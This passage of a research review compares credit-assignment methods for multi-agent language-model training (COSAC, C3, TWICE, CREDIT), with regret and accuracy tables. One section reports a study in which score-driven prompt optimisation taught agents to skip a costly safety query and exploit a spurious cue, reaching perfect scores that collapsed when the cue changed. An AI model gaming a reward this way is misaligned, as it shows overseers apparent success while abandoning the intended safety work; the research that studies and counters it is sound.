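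Pairs don't solve every problem of this kind. In the turn-based crate game, adding them leaves the fit unchanged, because what the additive fit misses depends on all three agents at once. We would need an entry for each of the eight combinations. With ten agents and four actions each, there are 40 single actions, 720 pairs and over a million full combinations, so the regression soon needs more runs than the team can carry out.

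### COSAC's results

In a test game with known rewards, between 2 and 10 agents acted in turn and each had four actions. All methods could request the same number of rewards. This table shows regret, averaged over rewards with different amounts of interaction:

| Agents | MAGRPO | C3 | COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.244 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.255 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.273 | 0.102 |

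COSAC's advantage grows with team size, as we would expect from a method that removes noise from teammates. C3 does badly here because it uses most of its rewards on replays, which leaves fewer for updates. Giving each method the same number of rewards therefore favours COSAC, while giving each the same number of generated tokens might favour C3.

The researchers then trained four small language models that answered science questions in turn, using ten questions on which the models at first disagreed. When the team earned its reward only for agreeing on the correct answer, the average reward during training was 0.721 with COSAC, 0.663 with MAGRPO and 0.564 with C3. The 17% reduction in regret that the paper reports is for COSAC relative to MAGRPO in this setting. When the reward depended on individual correctness, COSAC's average was still slightly higher, but MAGRPO ended with a better score,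 0.922 against 0.903.

The last test used a coding team of a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser. Their messages are free text, so COSAC first sorts each agent's messages into groups by meaning and treats each group as one action. It also fits pairs of groups. Over ten tasks, COSAC's regret was 0.052, 61% lower than MAGRPO's 0.133.

This headline figure depends heavily on one task, which accounts for 81% of the gain. Without that task, the reduction is 24%. COSAC won on four tasks, lost on four and tied on two, and the overall difference has a p-value of 0.051. Both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs, so the benefit was mostly faster learning on a few tasks. Sorting messages into groups also has a drawback, because the fitted reward doesn't distinguish a plan with a fatal error from a plan without one in the same group.

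### Replaying with the same luck

C3's replays differ partly because the later agents make new random choices. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) reduce this noise in *Same Luck, Different Choice* by reusing the random numbers. They tested their method, TWICE, on a single agent that answers questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, not on a team.

A language model can choose its next token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest. If we save those numbers and the search tool always returns the same results for the same query, we can reproduce the run. TWICE replaces one search query, then continues with the random numbers from the original run. It labels each number by turn, line and position, so a longer query doesn't shift the numbers that later turns receive. The original query's credit is the reward in the original run minus the reward in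 the replay.

We don't have to infer the noise here, because the program generated it. Surio and colleagues prove that the credit is correct on average, even if the two runs soon diverge, and that its variance is 1 − ρ times that of a replay with new random numbers, where ρ measures how closely the two outcomes are related. In their experiments ρ was 0.57, so the variance was 43% of the replay's.

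The improvement is greatest for decisions that make little difference. With new random numbers, two runs may end differently by luck and give the decision a false credit of +1 or −1, whereas with shared numbers they usually end the same way and the credit is 0. The researchers checked 1,036 decisions against values estimated from 128 runs each. Among decisions that had a noticeable effect, TWICE gave credit with the wrong sign 6.9% of the time, compared with 21.7% for replay with new random numbers.

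Average accuracy on seven question-answering tests rose as well:

| Model | GRPO | Replay with new random numbers | TWICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 37.4% | 40.3% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0% | 44.3% | 46.5% |

Both kinds of replay generated 1.7 times as many tokens as GRPO, but extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because doubling GRPO's runs raised its score by only 0.7 points in each model. If the tools return different results each time, ρ falls and the noise increases. Surio and colleagues simulated this by randomly replacing 30% of the retrieved passages. This lowered ρ to 0.36, but TWICE still beat ordinary replay by 1.7 points.

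### Rewarding information that changes a decision

A team can also succeed without the contribution we meant to reward. Malenfant (2026) studied this in a two-agent game in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each agent chooses among several options whose values are visible, but one option is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying for a query and giving up the chance of a reward for its own work. It can then post a warning.

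One method used only the game score to improve the agents' prompts. With the model Muse Spark 1.1, it raised team success from 22% to 100%, while agents went from making queries at 51% of opportunities to almost none. The agents had learned that the option with the highest value was always the unsafe one. With the same prompts, teams succeeded 12.5% of the time when Malenfant removed this pattern and never succeeded when he reversed it.

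His own method, CREDIT, also changes prompts rather than the models' weights. It builds sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on the visible values can solve all of them. It then replays each game with and without the query. A query's credit is its smallest gain across the set over the best replay without it. The credit is zero if that gain isn't positive or if the agent skips the query in at least one game.

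With CREDIT, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the query every time and succeeded in every test game, including those with the pattern removed or reversed. OLMo-7B, a much smaller model, succeeded 42% of the time in the original game, up from 3% with the score-based method. It made the query 99% of the time but often failed to pass on or use what it learned.

The replays also show a problem with the successful prompts. In the reversed game, the option with the lowest value is unsafe, so simply choosing the highest value works. Opus still paid for a query every time, although none of its queries improved the result, and 7% of Muse's did. CREDIT had taught these models to make queries, which was useful in training, but not to recognise when a query was useful.

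### Bias, noise and cost

| Method | Systematic error | Noise | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | none if the trace is complete | falls as each message gets more runs | later agents' messages and a reward for each replay |
| CCPO | the same offset for all messages at one point | depends on how well the remaining agents' reward works as a baseline | one more answer and check for each removal |
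| COSAC | interactions that the fit leaves out, and differences within a group of messages | low, because all runs contribute to one fit | later agents' messages, but no rewards |
| TWICE | none if the agent's tools are replayable | 43% of that of ordinary replay in its experiments | 0.7 extra tokens for each ordinary one |
| CREDIT | understates the average value of a query, since it uses the worst case | not reported | control over the hidden facts, and replays of every choice |

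COSAC needs fewer reward evaluations than C3 but does not necessarily generate less text. In the coding test, each update used 12 runs with four agents and four continuations per agent, for up to 192 continuations. C3 would need to generate about as many and evaluate the reward for each one. When the reward comes from a quick test of a program, generating the continuations probably takes more computation than scoring them, so COSAC saves little and adds the risk of a poor fit. When a person or a robot has to provide the reward, avoiding up to 192 evaluations per update could determine whether training is practical.

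If the trace is complete and rewards are easy to compute, C3 is the safer choice, because its errors shrink with more runs, while errors from a poor fit or a missing agent may not. Reusing random numbers across runs should make C3 more efficient. Each agent would need its own saved set, so that a longer message from one agent doesn't change the numbers another receives. Surio and colleagues didn't test this, and the gain might be smaller in a long chain, where each agent that reacts differently can make the two runs diverge further.
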